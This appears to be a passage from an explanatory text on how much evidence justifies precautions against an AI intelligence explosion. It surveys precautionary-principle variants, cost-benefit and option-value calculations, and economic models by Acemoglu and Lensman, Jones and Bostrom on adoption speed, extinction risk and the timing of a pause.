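How much evidence to require before acting against a new danger depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, how well a precaution would work and what its downsides would be. People disagree about all of these for an intelligence explosion. Counting past false alarms doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Lawyers and philosophers have tried to settle such cases with general principles, and economists with calculations.

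### Versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known official version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. It doesn't require any particular measure. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial because everyone already follows them. The history of asbestos suggests otherwise, since officials often took a lack of proof to mean that a product was safe.

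A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, their statement says that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity must bear the burden of proof. Under this version, an AI company would have to show that automating its research was safe before doing it. Continued uncertainty would lengthen the delay, as it would under the Statement on Superintelligence.

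The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006. It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for everyday use. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, it picks the first, however unlikely the 5 is. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

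| Condition | Does an intelligence explosion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Mostly. Forecasters give numbers, but they differ widely |
| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Disputed |
| The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if human extinction or a permanent seizure of power could follow |
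| The outcomes are realistic | Fairly clearly for faster AI progress, less clearly for extinction |

The condition about gains is the most problematic. A healthy person in a rich country might give up most of what superintelligence could add to keep what they have, but someone with a fatal disease probably would not. The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a country that halts its own AI research can't guarantee one if a careless rival continues. The worst outcome may then be the same with or without the halt, in which case maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

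Another weakness of maximin is that it assigns no value to a safeguard that halves the chance of a catastrophe, because the worst outcome remains just as bad. Most proposed precautions for an intelligence explosion lower the chance of a catastrophe without ruling it out, so judging them requires at least rough probabilities.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's version more generally, arguing that several different precautionary practices, taken from navigation, match people's intuitions better than his single principle does. The argument fits AI, where precautions such as a waiting period and an air-gapped network have little in common.

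### Sunstein's objection and the proactionary principle

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every option. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also avoid regulation that could create such risks. The principle would rule out automating AI research, which might lead to a loss of human control, but also forbidding it, which might delay medical treatments or let a more reckless country take the lead.

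Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. They say that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for asbestos, since banning it threatened nothing comparable to thousands of deaths a year, but less well for AI, where people on both sides can describe a catastrophe. Defenders also accept that a precaution shouldn't increase the overall danger, but applying that test means comparing the dangers, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Sunstein has since softened his position and accepted some role for the principle.

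In 2004, the philosopher Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle, called the proactionary principle. Its supporters want people to promote innovation and deal with problems as they arise. According to *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023), these supporters argue that uncertainty gives as much reason for hope as for fear, and that people can learn from their mistakes. They add that the harm caution does can be easy to overlook, because people don't miss a technology they never had. For example, banning pesticides in poor countries may increase malaria.

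Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept that putting safety first is not always right, since heroes rightly put other things first. But they think precaution becomes obligatory when a serious risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it. They borrow a comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person may choose to risk their own life but may not point the gun at someone else, however small the chance that it fires.

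This is a strong argument against letting a few AI companies decide for everyone. It helps less in deciding what the public should choose, because people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. The proactionary argument about mistakes has the same weakness as Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, since both assume that people survive the first failure.

Another alternative to early precaution is to make companies pay for any harm they cause. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability often works better than advance restrictions, although the best approach depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. Liability gives weak protection against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there might be no court left to hear the case.

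### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple calculation avoids some of these problems. A precaution is worth taking if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the danger, e is the share of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose the precaution costs 1, the loss would be 1,000, and the precaution would prevent 30% of it. The precaution is then worth taking if p is above 1/300, or about 0.33%. Even someone 99% sure that the danger doesn't exist should take it.

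A warning changes the probability. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real, and an alarm sounds in 80% of cases when it is real and in 20% of cases when it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases:

- The danger is real in 50, and the alarm sounds in 40 of them.
- The danger is not real in 950, and the alarm sounds in 190 of them.

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are true, so the probability of danger after an alarm is about 17%. Responding to every alarm is still worthwhile, because it costs 230 in total and prevents losses of 40 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 12,000.

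With a precaution this cheap, though, there is no need to wait for the alarm. The original 5% is already far above 0.33%. Even if the alarm stays silent, the danger is real in 10 of the remaining 770 cases, or 1.3%. The alarm matters only for more expensive precautions:

| Cost of the precaution | Probability needed | When it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | Immediately |
| 20 | 6.7% | After one alarm, when the probability is 17% |
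| 100 | 33% | After two independent alarms, when the probability is 46% |

Given these invented numbers, a graded response seems justified. Companies and governments would now adopt safeguards that impose little burden, make if-then commitments to more burdensome ones, and require more evidence before a long halt. Two alarms count as independent only if they don't share errors, so two analyses of one company's benchmark scores would not qualify.

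The table assumes that a precaution works as well after an alarm as before one, which requires enough lead time. For a precaution that costs 10, the expected net benefit is 5 if it is taken immediately and 9.7 if it is taken only after an alarm, because waiting usually avoids the expense. But if the precaution prevents only 10% of the loss when started late, instead of 30%, the expected net benefit of waiting falls to 1.7. It is then better to act before any warning, even though the precaution will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

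### Where the rule fails

The rule is of limited use when nobody knows the probability. If credible estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, even the cheapest precaution in the table is justified at 10% but not at 0.1%. Averaging the two gives about 5%, which favours acting, but that average comes almost entirely from the higher estimate.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons for giving extra weight to bad outcomes when a danger is uncertain. Some people are cautious because they don't know the probabilities, while others would be cautious even if they did. Better measurements of AI progress could reassure the first group but might not change the minds of the second.

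People also disagree about the size of the loss. Someone who counts future generations might put the loss from human extinction a thousand times higher than someone who counts only people alive today, which would lower the probability needed to justify the cheapest precaution from 0.33% to 0.00033%. If the loss is infinite, any chance of it justifies any expense. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* argues that precaution should be decisive when an uncertain risk is one of ruin, because the numbers needed to calculate are missing or potentially infinite. But people can imagine ruin following from almost any choice, including the precaution itself, so they still need Gardiner's condition that the danger be realistic.

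Repeated false alarms can make a precaution less effective. Suppose each one halves the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, because fewer people cooperate the next time. The precaution that costs 20 then prevents an expected loss of 52 at the first alarm, 26 at the second, and 13 at the third. The third alarm is not worth acting on, even if it is as likely to be true as the first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that people who see an early AI pause as pointless may refuse a later one that would be useful. He adds that unheeded calls for a pause can discredit the people who made them if no catastrophe follows. Telling people in advance how many false alarms to expect might preserve some trust.

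Precautions can create new dangers. At a 5% probability, the cheapest precaution has a net benefit of 14. If it also created more than a 1.4% chance of an equally large disaster, it would do more harm than good. Bostrom shares other critics' worries about careless rivals and authoritarian enforcement, and adds that a pause in AI development could push work from civilian companies to the military. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that ending it set off the explosive advance it was meant to prevent.

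### Keeping options open

The simple rule treats a decision as final, but people can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more gives an extra reason to avoid irreversible choices. People who preserve an old forest now can still clear it for farmland next year, but if they clear it now, they can't quickly restore it. Preserving it therefore has an option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information.

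Suppose a company can automate its research for a gain of 10 if this is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, with a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than never doing it. A year's delay reduces the gain to 9, but the company might learn something in that time:

| What the company does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead now | 4.5 |
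| Waits a year, learns nothing, and goes ahead | 3.6 |
| Waits a year, runs a test as accurate as the earlier alarm, and goes ahead only if it is silent | 5.8 |
| Waits a year, learns for certain whether it is safe, and goes ahead only if it is | 8.6 |

Waiting helps only because of the information it provides. A delay without safety tests leaves the company worse off than no delay, and so does a delay with tests whose results it ignores. The calculation also assumes that the company will still have the choice in a year. If a rival automates its own research first, the company may have given up its lead without preserving the option for anyone else.

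The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980. When a technology is new, people can control it easily but know too little about its effects to decide how. By the time they know enough, so many people depend on it that changing it has become expensive and slow. He wanted people to choose technologies they could correct later, rather than rely on predicting their effects.

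An intelligence explosion would make Collingridge's dilemma worse by leaving governments less time between learning enough to act and being too late to do so. If it takes eight months to confirm that progress has doubled in speed, as in the earlier example, a better training method could spread to several companies in that time. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments now build the capacity to regulate AI, without yet deciding which rules to impose. They think the case for keeping options open is overwhelming for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible. Reporting rules, trained inspectors and a tested way to pause research fit this approach because they would let a government act quickly without requiring it to act.

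### Slow adoption under uncertainty

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman work out what option value implies for a technology that spreads through the whole economy. They assume that the technology makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't stop using it. In their model, a more capable technology would do more damage, and people become more confident that no disaster is coming as time passes without one.

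In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology could not then switch back, and their losses would be between one and five times what they produce.

The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen only to about 8%, and under the formula for this policy just 3% to 5% of sectors should be using the technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

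A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because faster growth increases the damage from a disaster. It also puts more of the benefit in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller part of it. Companies would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they don't pay for all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

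If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, the result on growth reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread sooner, though still gradually. Faster adoption can also be best if rules prevent misuse. Using the technology in a few sectors might teach people how to make it safe, but the main model assumes that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

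These results apply only loosely to an intelligence explosion. The model requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future (4% in the example), and an explosion might push growth far above that. The model also describes how widely people use a technology, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside one company before other sectors adopted the technology.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

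In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but that each year of use also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain justifies the risk. As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

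How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times as rich and would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the wellbeing that consumption can bring has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

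In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction they should accept for each kind of benefit, including a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
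| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption soon adds little to wellbeing. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds that the same weighting can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because a huge number of future people would live longer.

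These results depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom focuses on whether to wait before launching superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. His analysis counts only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life if its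 chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime. If the initial risk is p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. (The r here is unrelated to the returns parameter.) It gives these delays:

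| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, the best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Launching can be the best choice even when the risk is alarming. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is as soon as it drops below about 19%.

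Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, often for a few months or years, before full deployment. An intelligence explosion would make pausing harder, because competition would be strongest at that point and a company already using the system for research might miss the right moment to pause before anyone had measured the acceleration.

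Different assumptions can justify a much longer delay. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, it could be worth waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years. Discounting the future also favours waiting, unless superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. Future generations could matter most of all, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity and finds that it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. That is far below 97%, though still higher than many people would accept.

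Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the conclusion depends on unusual assumptions that most readers would miss, and another replied that the title states those assumptions. The subtitle does say that the paper concerns existing people, but the 97% figure is easy to quote without that condition. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future should not use the figure to set policy.

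Bostrom doesn't treat his models as policy advice, because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it needs no new system of control and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of such a pause. The leader can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.
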